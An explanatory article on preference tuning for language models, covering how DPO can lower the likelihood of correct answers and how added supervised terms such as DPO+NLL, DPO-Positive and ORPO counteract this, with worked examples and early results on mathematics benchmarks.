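# Adding a supervised likelihood term to preference losses to protect accuracy on mathematics and reasoning

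## What does preference tuning do to the likelihood of a correct answer?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust the model's parameters so that it favours the better one. The best-known method that works directly on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Training with DPO often makes the better answer less likely than it was at the start, even while the gap in likelihood between the two answers widens. In mathematics the better answer is a correct solution, and several research groups suspect that making it less likely limits gains in accuracy or even reduces it. A common remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss that acts only on the likelihood of the better answer.

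### Likelihoods and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes very small as the answer gets longer, so practitioners use the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

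A 100-token solution with a log-likelihood of −40 has a length-normalised log-likelihood (the sum divided by the number of tokens) of −0.40, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 67 per cent. The whole solution has a probability of about four in a billion billion. Such a low probability is normal, because a model can word the same solution in an enormous number of ways and the probability is spread over all of them. The change in this figure during training is what matters.

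Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change the likelihood of a correct answer. The developer supplies answers worth imitating, and training raises their log-likelihood by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. SFT does not use rejected answers, which is a weakness. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the log-likelihood of incorrect solutions to the same problems also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

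Each example in preference tuning consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. For ordinary chat data, a person or a strong model judges which answer is better. For mathematics, the answers can be checked against an answer key. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each training problem from the model itself, then made ten pairs per problem, each with one solution that reached the correct final answer and one that didn't. Because only the final answer is checked, a chosen solution may contain faulty reasoning. Such data are on-policy, meaning that the model in training, or its latest version, wrote them. Off-policy answers come from other models or from people.

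### The DPO loss

DPO needs a fixed point of comparison. Before training starts, the developer freezes a copy of the model, usually as it stands after supervised fine-tuning. This copy is the reference model. The implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x is then

reward(y) = β × [log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)]

where p is the probability under the model in training, p_ref the probability under the reference model, and beta (β) a positive constant that the developer picks, often 0.1. An answer that has become more likely since the start of training has a positive reward, and one that has become less likely has a negative reward. The margin is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's reward, and the loss for one pair is

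DPO loss = −log σ(margin), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ climbs from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

*Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, derives this form from the older problem of finding the model that maximizes reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution. Solving it for the reward gives the log-ratio above plus β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. This sum is infeasible to compute for a language model, but it depends only on the prompt, so the β log Z(x) term is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the rejected reward is subtracted from the chosen one. The cancellation is why DPO needs little compute, but it also means the loss does not depend on whether the likelihoods of the two answers rose or fell together.

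For example, suppose both answers have 100 tokens and beta is 0.1. At the start the model and its reference copy are identical, so both rewards are zero.

| | At the start | After training | Another route to the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, chosen | −40 | −45 | −35 |
| Log-likelihood, rejected | −42 | −60 | −50 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
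| Margin | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

In the middle column, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.241, which looks like success on a training chart. But the chosen solution has become about 148 times less likely (e^5 is roughly 148), and the rejected one about 66 million times less likely. In the last column, the loss is identical, but the chosen solution has become 148 times *more* likely. The typical probability of a token in the chosen solution falls only from 67 to 64 per cent in the middle column, but over 100 tokens this compounds to the 148-fold drop.

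The DPO loss can fall without any change in the chosen answer's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss against the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, for a toy case in which the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The loss is lowest where the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's. This is because the logarithm is steepest near zero, so slightly reducing an already small probability changes the loss more than adding the same amount to a larger one.

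### Why the chosen answer falls too

In practice, training often lowers the likelihood of the chosen answer, as the loss permits. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, plotted the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers over training for four values of beta between 0.02 and 0.2. In every run, the margin grew and both rewards went negative; a higher beta reduced the movement but did not reverse it. Pang and colleagues saw the log-likelihood of the chosen answers fall on their mathematical pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used the name likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers even as training reduces the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier works that report it, and Chen, Chen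 and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still describe it as a critical issue for methods of this type.

Each DPO update has two terms of equal weight, one that pushes the log-likelihood of the chosen answer up and one that pushes that of the rejected answer down. The chosen answer can still become less likely because both terms act on the same parameters. Their weight is β × σ(−margin), so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. In the worked example, the weight falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.02 at the end.

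Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement and give it a compact form. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-likelihood, that is, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g_r the same for the rejected answer. After one small step,

change in chosen ≈ C × (|g_c|² − g_c·g_r)

change in rejected ≈ C × (g_c·g_r − |g_r|²)

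where C is a positive number that combines the step size with the weight above. The inner product g_c·g_r is large when the parameter changes that raise one answer also raise the other. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that |g_c|² is 10, |g_r|² is 33 and the inner product is 15. The chosen answer then moves by −5 and the rejected one by −18, the proportions of the worked example. With an inner product of 5 the chosen answer would have gained 5 instead.

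So the chosen answer becomes more likely only while the inner product stays below |g_c|², and the rejected answer becomes less likely only while it stays below |g_r|². The margin grows either way. Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, so both answers can become less likely. On a summarisation dataset, they show one run in which this happened and another in which both answers became more likely.

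Shared text is one thing that makes the inner product large. Yuan and colleagues work out, position by position, the effect of one training step on two answers that differ only in a single token in the middle. Tokens before the difference keep the same likelihood because the two pushes cancel. At the difference, the chosen token becomes more likely. The shared tokens after it become less likely in the chosen answer, and the total fall grows with the number of these tokens.

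That last result comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Training changes a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. Suppose a token that appears in both answers has probability 0.9 after the correct step and 0.7 after the wrong one. The chosen answer pushes its score up by 0.1, and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.3. If both updates act on the same parameters, the net effect is −0.2. The derivation assumes that shared tokens are more likely in the chosen context than in the rejected one, which seems reasonable for a solution that continues sensibly after a correct step.

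On this account, mathematical solutions seem poorly suited to preference tuning. Two attempts at the same word problem often share the set-up, the order of the steps and most of the phrasing, but diverge at a single multiplication.

To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, to label the sentiment of short messages, varying only the wording of the answers. The chosen answer became more likely when each answer was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when both answers had the same extra words after the label, and its likelihood fell further when that shared ending was longer. Consistent with this, the gradients of the two label words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the identical words around them were strongly aligned.

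Razin and colleagues found displacement even when the two answers shared no text. They used DPO to train three models of one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt with two one-token answers. In one model, OLMo-1B, training to favour "No" over "Never" took the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. The conflict with the one-word result above probably arises because the two analyses let training change different parts of the model. The theorem of Yuan and colleagues for single tokens freezes the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes the next token, and adjusts only the last layer. Razin and colleagues let the hidden states change too, and then the chosen token's probability falls further the more closely its output vector aligns with that of the rejected token.

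They also doubt that similarity should be measured by counting differences in wording. Their own measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, sums the model's hidden vectors over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They ranked pairs from a set of chat preferences by this score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The change in the chosen answers' likelihood consistently followed the score, from an increase in the lowest-scoring groups to the largest drop in the highest-scoring group. Edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these changes. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer tended to be longer than the chosen one.

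This is compatible with the token-by-token analysis, which concerns near-identical texts, and those are rare in chat data. But it does mean that having solutions that differ in only a few steps is just a risk factor, and that what matters is how similar the model's internal representations of them are.

The likelihood fell more steeply when Pang and colleagues started DPO from a model already fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument from earlier work that may explain this. If the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference model, the average of log p − log p_ref over them equals minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is never negative. Any departure from the reference model must therefore lower the log-likelihood of the chosen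 answers on average. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers first brings the reference model close to meeting this condition. The argument does not apply when the chosen answers are not typical of the reference model, and their likelihood rose in the low-scoring groups of Razin and colleagues. The summary therefore goes too far in concluding that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen likelihood.

### Where the lost probability goes

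The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected answers together lose probability, other text must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked a range of answers similar to the chosen or the rejected one during off-policy DPO and found that none of them became more likely. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect". When training pushes one token down, the softmax moves probability mainly to the token that was already the most likely, and also takes some from tokens whose probabilities lie between those two.

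Pushing down an unlikely token can shift much more probability than that token held. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on their scores to make the last token less likely. The new probabilities are about 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.002. The leading token gains nine percentage points, although the last token had only one to lose. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, which the step was not meant to lower, and if the chosen answer uses one of them at that position, it becomes less likely too. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer works against this, and Ren and Sutherland caution that the interaction over whole sequences is more complicated than the one-token case.

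Squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable, which is typical of off-policy pairs, where another model or a person wrote both answers. The effect should be weaker for on-policy pairs, but it can still occur. The mathematical pairs of Pang and colleagues were mostly the model's own samples, and the chosen solutions still lost likelihood. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration of likelihood in Pythia-410M, another very small model, trained on chat preferences. Both answers became less likely, while the outputs in which the model was already most confident became more likely.

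Whether this does harm depends on which outputs gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when those outputs are as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Both kinds occurred in their one-token experiments. When training lowered the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, much of it went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When training lowered the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Catastrophic displacement also occurred with full-length answers, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. In over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, and DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

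When a correct mathematical solution loses probability, the effect would be benign if that probability moved to a different correct derivation, and bad if it moved to a wrong derivation or to no derivation at all. Cho and colleagues stress the bad outcome, because when both answers in a pair lose probability, it moves to answers outside the training data, about which the preferences contain no information. It is much harder to establish which outcome dominates in long solutions than in one-word answers. Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work, and Lambert notes that the practical impact of displacement is not well known.

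### Lower likelihood, lower accuracy and smaller gains

Discussions of displacement tend to conflate three findings that need separate evidence: that the chosen solutions have become less likely, that the model solves fewer problems than before, or that it solves more problems than before but fewer than it would have under a different loss.

Likelihood is measured on particular texts in the training data, while accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, or MATH, a harder set from competitions, is measured on the final answers to new problems. In the worked example, the model's chance of writing that exact solution fell from about four in a billion billion to about three in a hundred billion billion, which is negligible in both cases. If a tester samples solutions at random, accuracy depends on the combined probability of every solution that reaches the right answer. If the tester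 takes the most likely token at each step, accuracy depends on whether the single resulting solution reaches the right answer. Accuracy can improve under either method even as the recorded solution becomes less likely.

Still, a fall in the likelihood of the chosen answer is a bigger problem in mathematics than in chat. A chosen chat answer may be only the better of two poor answers, in which case a lower likelihood is acceptable. Yuan and colleagues point out that chosen solutions to mathematical problems are often what we want the model to write, so their likelihood should rise or at least not fall.

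In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, plain DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen solutions but still raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6 to 61.8 per cent. Adding an NLL term to the loss and training on the same pairs produced a larger gain, to 73.1 per cent. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports an outright loss on MATH, where DPO took a seven-billion-parameter model from 32.6 to 28.3 per cent. But the same training raised the model's success on mathematical problems that allow several turns of feedback from 28.4 to 32.4 per cent. These results date from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

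Neither result shows that the falling likelihood caused the disappointing accuracy. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) compares DPO with a method that keeps the likelihood of the chosen answer from falling. It finds that DPO lowered most of a Mixtral-8×7B model's reasoning scores, while the other method did better. The paper hypothesizes that the difference in likelihood is the cause, but a comparison between two whole methods can't isolate that effect.

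Three kinds of method act directly on the likelihood of the chosen answer, though not all of them began as repairs to DPO. DPO+NLL adds the weighted negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer to the DPO loss, so every training step also pushes up that answer's likelihood. DPO-Positive adds a penalty inside the DPO loss that applies only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers as its main loss, adds a small preference term, and needs no reference model.

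## How do the added supervised terms work?

A supervised term makes the loss depend on the chosen answer's own likelihood, not only on its margin over the rejected answer. DPO+NLL, DPO-Positive and ORPO differ in how strongly they change the likelihood of each answer.

### Upward and downward weights

In a training step, each of these losses pushes the chosen answer's log-likelihood up with some weight u and the rejected answer's down with some weight d. In plain DPO both weights are β × σ(−margin). Once they differ, the gradient formula of Yuan and colleagues from the previous section becomes

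change in chosen ∝ u × |g_c|² − d × g_c·g_r

change in rejected ∝ u × g_c·g_r − d × |g_r|²

When the two gradients overlap (g_c·g_r > 0), the chosen answer gains likelihood only if u/d is above g_c·g_r / |g_c|², and the rejected answer loses likelihood only if u/d is below |g_r|² / (g_c·g_r). With the earlier illustrative values (|g_c|² = 10, |g_r|² = 33 and g_c·g_r = 15), these thresholds are 1.5 and 2.2.

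Plain DPO has a ratio of 1, which is below 1.5, so both answers become less likely. A ratio between 1.5 and 2.2 makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Above 2.2, the rejected answer also becomes more likely, which is the known weakness of supervised fine-tuning, where d is zero. The lower threshold can never exceed the upper one, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but the range between them is narrow when the gradients point in nearly the same direction. Real thresholds differ from pair to pair and shift during training, so no fixed ratio suits every pair.

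### Adding the negative log-likelihood

Pang and colleagues train on the loss

DPO+NLL loss = −log σ(margin) − (α / n) × log p(y_c | x)

where y_c is the chosen answer, n its number of tokens, and alpha (α) the weight of the NLL term. The derivative of −log σ(margin) with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin), and the margin contains β times the chosen log-likelihood minus β times the rejected one. The weights are therefore

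u = β × σ(−margin) + α / n

d = β × σ(−margin)

The NLL term adds a constant to the upward weight and does not change the downward one. It needs almost no extra computation, because the DPO loss already requires the chosen answer's log-likelihood. When Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on a set of chat preferences, DPO took 6 hours 10 minutes and DPO+NLL took 6 hours 12 minutes.

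The supervised term is meant to prevent the margin from growing while both answers become less likely. Cho and colleagues also describe the term as a divergence because, averaged over many examples, the NLL of the chosen answers equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of chosen answers to the model, plus a constant that training can't change. Minimizing it pulls the model towards the chosen answers as a group, and away from the text outside the training data that DPO alone may make more likely. The term pulls the model towards the data rather than the reference model, and these two directions can conflict.

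### The effect of dividing by length

Cho and colleagues sum the NLL over tokens without dividing by n, as do Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) in *Rainbow PO*, a comparison of DPO variants. In the summed form, the upward weight is β × σ(−margin) + α. For a 100-token solution, an alpha of 1 in the length-normalised form has the same effect as an alpha of 0.01 in the summed form, so two papers that both report "alpha = 1" may have used supervised terms whose weights differ by a factor of 100.

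The table gives the weights for a 100-token chosen solution, with beta at 0.1 and alpha at 1.

| Margin | Downward weight, both forms | Upward weight, length-normalised | Ratio | Upward weight, summed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.050 | 0.060 | 1.2 | 1.050 | 21 |
| 1.3 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 1.5 | 1.021 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0147 | 3.1 | 1.005 | 212 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.0107 | 16 | 1.001 | about 1,500 |

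In the illustrative geometry, the length-normalised term starts with a ratio of 1.2, which is too low to stop the chosen solution's probability from falling, though it falls 40 per cent more slowly than under DPO. The summed term's ratio starts at 21, far above the upper threshold of 2.2, so the rejected solution's probability would rise along with the chosen one's. The first steps of training with the summed term would be close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

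Length normalisation also changes how the term treats short and long solutions. A 20-token solution starts with a ratio of 2, while a 400-token solution starts with a ratio of 1.05. The term therefore protects long derivations least, even though a slight fall per token compounds over more tokens in them. The summed form protects each token equally, but a 400-token solution then contributes 20 times as many token updates to a training batch as a 20-token one, so long solutions dominate the supervised part of the update. Neither form is obviously right for mathematics, where the length of a solution depends a lot on the problem.

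### Does the NLL term outweigh DPO tenfold?

Cho and colleagues argue that DPO+NLL overcorrects because the NLL term pushes up the preferred response's log-probability much more strongly than the DPO term does. The NLL term contributes α to this push, and the DPO term contributes β × σ(−margin). They conclude that with the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the NLL contribution is at least ten times as large.

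In the summed form, the DPO part never exceeds 0.1, because σ never exceeds 1. At the start the DPO part is 0.05, and the NLL part is 20 times as large.

The tenfold figure is wrong for the length-normalised form at the start and for much of training. On a 100-token solution, the NLL part starts at 0.01 and the DPO part at 0.05. The two become equal at a margin of about 2.2, and the NLL part reaches ten times the DPO part only at a margin of about 4.6. Cho and colleagues credit the loss to Pang and colleagues, among others, and criticise the settings that Pang and colleagues used on grade-school mathematics. But Pang and colleagues divide by length, so the tenfold figure doesn't describe their recipe.

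A paper's formula may not match what its experiments ran. Cho and colleagues built their training on TRL, a widely used software library for preference tuning, and a library can average over tokens where a paper's formula sums. Anyone who copies a value of alpha from a paper should also check the code.

### Why a constant alpha gains influence

A second part of the argument by Cho and colleagues holds for both forms. As training separates the two answers, the margin grows and σ(−margin) approaches zero, so the DPO part of the update fades while alpha stays fixed. A pair that the model already separates well then contributes little as a preference, but it still contributes as an example to imitate. This is why the ratios in the table rise. Late in training, DPO+NLL approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

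In the length-normalised form, the chosen solution slowly loses likelihood before it recovers. With the illustrative gradients, the recovery starts at a margin of about 1.4, where the ratio passes 1.5. The gradients won't stay fixed for that long in a real run, so the figure only shows the order of events.

The NLL term has a constant weight, but its gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain of the chosen answer, which limits the term's growing influence. This limit takes effect late, when the model can nearly recite the answer. Cho and colleagues show this in a deliberately extreme run. They trained a small Qwen model with DPO+NLL for 100 passes over one per cent of a chat dataset, which drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 100 per cent.

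The other limit comes from training in rounds. Pang and colleagues generate new pairs after each round and make the latest model the new reference. This resets every implicit reward to zero and returns the DPO part of the update to its full strength of β/2, which doesn't happen in a single long run. The ratio for a 100-token solution is therefore 1.2 again at the start of each round.

In the first round of Pang and colleagues, adding the length-normalised term raised the average log-likelihood of the chosen solutions, as intended, whereas plain DPO had lowered it. The average log-likelihood of the rejected solutions fell. Both changes went in the same direction whether training started from the original chat model or from a model first fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. Under plain DPO, the likelihood of the chosen solutions had fallen more steeply from the fine-tuned model, so supervised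 training before DPO doesn't replace a supervised term during DPO.

### DPO-Positive: a penalty with a threshold

The NLL term pushes the chosen answer up whatever its current likelihood. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the answer has become less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both restate the loss, and their versions agree:

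DPO-Positive loss = −log σ(margin − λ × max(0, −reward(y_c)))

Lambda (λ) weights the penalty. If the chosen answer's implicit reward is positive or zero, the max function returns zero and the loss is plain DPO. If the reward is negative, the penalty reduces the margin, which raises the loss. Xie and colleagues interpret the penalty as a conditional supervised loss that compensates for too strong a push against the rejected answer.

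While the penalty is active, the expression inside σ equals (1 + λ) × reward(y_c) − reward(y_r), where y_r is the rejected answer. The weights follow directly:

u = β × (1 + λ) × σ(−m′)

d = β × σ(−m′)

where m′ is the margin after the penalty. The ratio is (1 + λ) to 1 for an answer of any length. Cho and colleagues set lambda to 5, which gives 6 to 1, and Xie and colleagues set it to 50, which gives 51 to 1. While the penalty is inactive the ratio is 1 to 1. It is inactive at the very start, too, because the model and its reference copy are identical and the chosen reward is exactly zero. The first step is therefore a plain DPO step.

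A penalty inside the sigmoid also strengthens the downward push on the rejected solution, which an added NLL term does not do. In the previous section's worked pair, where both solutions lose likelihood, the chosen reward ends at −0.5 and the margin at 1.3, and DPO gives each solution a weight of 0.021. With lambda at 5, the penalty of 2.5 gives an adjusted margin of −1.2, so the loss treats the pair as badly separated. The weight rises to 0.46 on the chosen solution and to 0.077 on the rejected one, which is more than three times its DPO weight.

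The illustrative gradients can be used to work out how a single pair's log-likelihoods change over many steps. A plain DPO step lowers the chosen log-likelihood by 0.25 units and the rejected one by 0.9. As soon as the chosen log-likelihood drops below its reference level, the penalty switches on, and a step with lambda at 5 raises the two by 2.25 and 2.85 respectively. The chosen log-likelihood is then above the threshold again, and plain DPO resumes. One penalised step for every nine plain ones keeps the chosen log-likelihood level, while the rejected one falls by about 0.5 per step on average. The average ratio of upward to downward weight is then exactly 1.5, the lowest ratio that stops the chosen log-likelihood from falling.

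DPO-Positive thus supplies only as much supervision as a pair needs. In this idealised picture, a larger lambda makes the penalised steps rarer but stronger, without changing their average effect. Real training takes larger steps on many pairs at once, so lambda will matter more in practice. Xie and colleagues point out that developers need to tune it together with beta.

Because the penalty works this way, it does not reward the model for raising a chosen answer's probability above its reference level, a limitation to which Cho and colleagues object. The loss can approach zero if the rejected answer's probability falls toward zero while the chosen answer's stays the same. When Cho and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train a small network on four artificial prompts with four possible answers each, the chosen answer's probability for one prompt ended close to its starting value. This outcome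 is not inevitable, since DPO-Positive did make the chosen answers more likely in their run with the Qwen model, though by less than DPO+NLL did.

They also object that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability is close to zero. This objection applies better to one-token answers than to long solutions, where the penalty acts early. In a toy case where the chosen probability halves from 0.4 to 0.2, the penalty is only 0.35 with beta at 0.1 and lambda at 5. In the worked pair, each token's probability falls only slightly, but the loss sums the changes over 100 tokens, so the penalty is 2.5.

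A loss can also raise the ratio u/d by weakening the downward push. Xie and colleagues prefer this approach because they attribute the problem to penalizing the rejected answer too heavily. Their MinorDPO replaces the rejected answer's reward with max(0, reward(y_r)), so the downward push stops once the trained model gives that answer a lower probability than the reference model does. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. With an equal mixture and a beta of 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's probability can add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. Neither method contains a supervised term, and both are natural alternatives to the methods that do.

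### ORPO: supervision first, preference second

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) addresses the rising likelihood of rejected answers during supervised training, rather than falling likelihood. When Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, on only the chosen answers of a chat dataset, the log-likelihood of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones. They argue that supervised training adapts a model to a kind of text but doesn't penalize an unwanted style within that kind. In their view, adding a minor penalty on the rejected style should be enough, and developers could then teach the task and the preference in one stage instead of two. Their argument concerns the style of chat answers and doesn't mention wrong steps in a calculation, and they did not aim to protect mathematical accuracy.

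ORPO first converts each answer's log-likelihood into a typical token probability, P = exp(log p(y | x) / n). For the chosen solution in the worked pair, P is 0.67 at the start. The odds are P / (1 − P), here about 2.0. With z for the logarithm of the chosen answer's odds divided by the rejected answer's odds,

ORPO loss = −log P(y_c) − λ × log σ(z)

The ORPO loss adds a length-normalised negative log-likelihood, with a weight of 1, to a preference term multiplied by lambda. A larger lambda therefore gives the supervised term relatively less weight, the opposite of its effect in DPO-Positive. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models.

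ORPO has no reference model, so it runs one model on two answers in each step, while DPO runs two models. ORPO therefore needs less memory, but its loss doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues describe the supervised term in such reference-free losses as a regulariser, meaning that it provides some of the stability that the reference model provides in DPO.

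The weights on the two log-likelihoods are

u = (1 / n_c) × [1 + λ × σ(−z) / (1 − P(y_c))]

d = (1 / n_r) × λ × σ(−z) / (1 − P(y_r))

where n_c and n_r are the lengths of the chosen and the rejected answer. At the start of the worked example, with lambda at 0.1, the upward weight is 0.0115 and the downward weight 0.0014, a ratio of about 8 to 1. With lambda at 1 the ratio falls to about 1.7.

Hong and colleagues state that the factor 1 / (1 − P) strengthens the update when an answer's likelihood is low, but their formula implies the opposite. The factor is 1.1 when P is 0.1 and 10 when P is 0.9, so it strengthens the update more when the likelihood is high. If the rejected answer's likelihood stays fixed, the chosen answer's weight doesn't grow without bound, because σ(−z) shrinks as the factor grows.

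The preference loss uses odds instead of plain probabilities to keep the penalty on rejected answers mild. For the same two probabilities, the logarithm of the odds ratio is usually further from zero than the logarithm of the probability ratio. A modest difference in likelihood is therefore enough to lower the loss, and training suppresses the rejected answer less. In an experiment that used the probability ratio instead, the log-likelihoods of rejected answers quickly fell below −4. With the odds ratio, they fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

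The odds ratio alone gives little protection to the chosen answer. Zhao and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term is close to −log σ(Δ / (1 − P(y_r))) when Δ is positive and small, where Δ is the chosen answer's average log-likelihood per token minus the rejected answer's. In the worked pair, this approximation gives 0.058 for z at the start, and the exact value is 0.059. Apart from the scaling factor, this is DPO with length normalisation and without a reference model. It depends mostly on Δ, which can grow while both answers become less likely, so ORPO relies on the NLL term to keep the chosen answer likely.

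Hong and colleagues observed this dependence when they trained the open model Mistral-7B on chat preferences with three values of lambda. At 0.1, the likelihood of the chosen answers rose and that of the rejected ones did not fall. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely. Yet in OPT-350M, trained on a different chat dataset, a lambda of 1.0 raised the likelihood of the chosen answers about as much as supervised fine-tuning alone, and lowered that of the rejected ones. The lambda at which the preference term outweighs the supervised term evidently depends on the model and the data.

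Some preference losses contained a supervised term before ORPO and DPO+NLL. Zhao and colleagues include two other losses with such a term in their comparison. SLiC-HF, from 2023, adds one to a hinge loss, max(0, δ − margin), where δ is a fixed target. Once the margin passes δ, the preference part has no gradient and only the supervised term still contributes one, whereas in DPO+NLL the preference gradient fades gradually. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) keeps DPO's logistic function, drops the reference model and adds a supervised term.

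### The worked pair under each loss

The table applies each loss to the worked pair, with 100 tokens per answer and beta at 0.1 where the loss uses it.

| Loss | At the start (−40, −42) | Both fall (−45, −60) | Chosen rises (−35, −50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| DPO+NLL, length-normalised, alpha 1 | 1.093 | 0.691 | 0.591 |
| DPO+NLL, summed, alpha 1 | 40.693 | 45.241 | 35.241 |
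| DPO-Positive, lambda 5 | 0.693 | 1.463 | 0.241 |
| ORPO, lambda 0.1 | 0.466 | 0.503 | 0.400 |

Unlike plain DPO, every loss with a supervised term is lower when the chosen solution's probability rises than when the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected solutions fall. When both fall, the loss increases under summed DPO+NLL, DPO-Positive and ORPO, so these resist the drift at the settings shown. Under length-normalised DPO+NLL, the loss still drops from 1.093 to 0.691, because the DPO part falls by 0.452 while the NLL part rises by only 0.05.

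This resistance depends on the settings as much as on the design. With the same drift, the loss for length-normalised DPO+NLL rises only if alpha is above 9, while the summed form requires an alpha above 0.09. DPO-Positive's loss rises only if lambda is above 2.6. ORPO's loss rises only if lambda is below about 0.36, and at a lambda of 1.0 it falls from 1.064 to 0.975.

However, a loss value doesn't predict what training will do. The optimiser follows the gradient at the model's current parameters, and each step also affects thousands of other solutions that depend on the same parameters. Pang and colleagues used the length-normalised term with an alpha of 1, and the likelihood of their chosen solutions rose, even though that term looks too weak to stop the drift when judged by the table alone.

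## What did the first experiments on mathematics and reasoning show?

The main early evidence for the NLL term in mathematics comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which Pang and colleagues released on 30 April 2024. Preference training in rounds had already improved chat models, but it had brought only moderate gains on reasoning tests and had sometimes lowered scores. Researchers training models in rounds on reasoning problems usually used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. Pang and colleagues wanted the model to learn from its wrong solutions too.

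The absolute scores reported by Pang and colleagues are now out of date. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, which solved 12.5 per cent of the MATH test problems before further training. A year later, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about a ninth as many parameters and already solved 47.4 per cent of a 500-problem selection from MATH. The comparison between losses is still informative, because Pang and colleagues trained the same model on the same pairs with and without the NLL term.

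### One round of training

On GSM8K, a round consists of five steps.

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. It samples at temperature 0.8, which makes its choice of tokens slightly less random than its own probabilities would.
2. The developers compare each final answer with the answer key. Solutions with a matching answer go into a correct pool and all others into a wrong pool.
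3. They form ten pairs per problem by going through both pools in parallel, and return to the start of a pool when it runs out.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO+NLL, with beta at 0.1 and alpha at 1. The reference model is the model that wrote the solutions.
5. The trained model starts the next round and writes new solutions to the same problems. The old pairs play no further part.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A solution that ends in 72 would go into the pool of correct solutions, while one that stopped after correctly finding the 24 clips for May would go into the pool of wrong ones.

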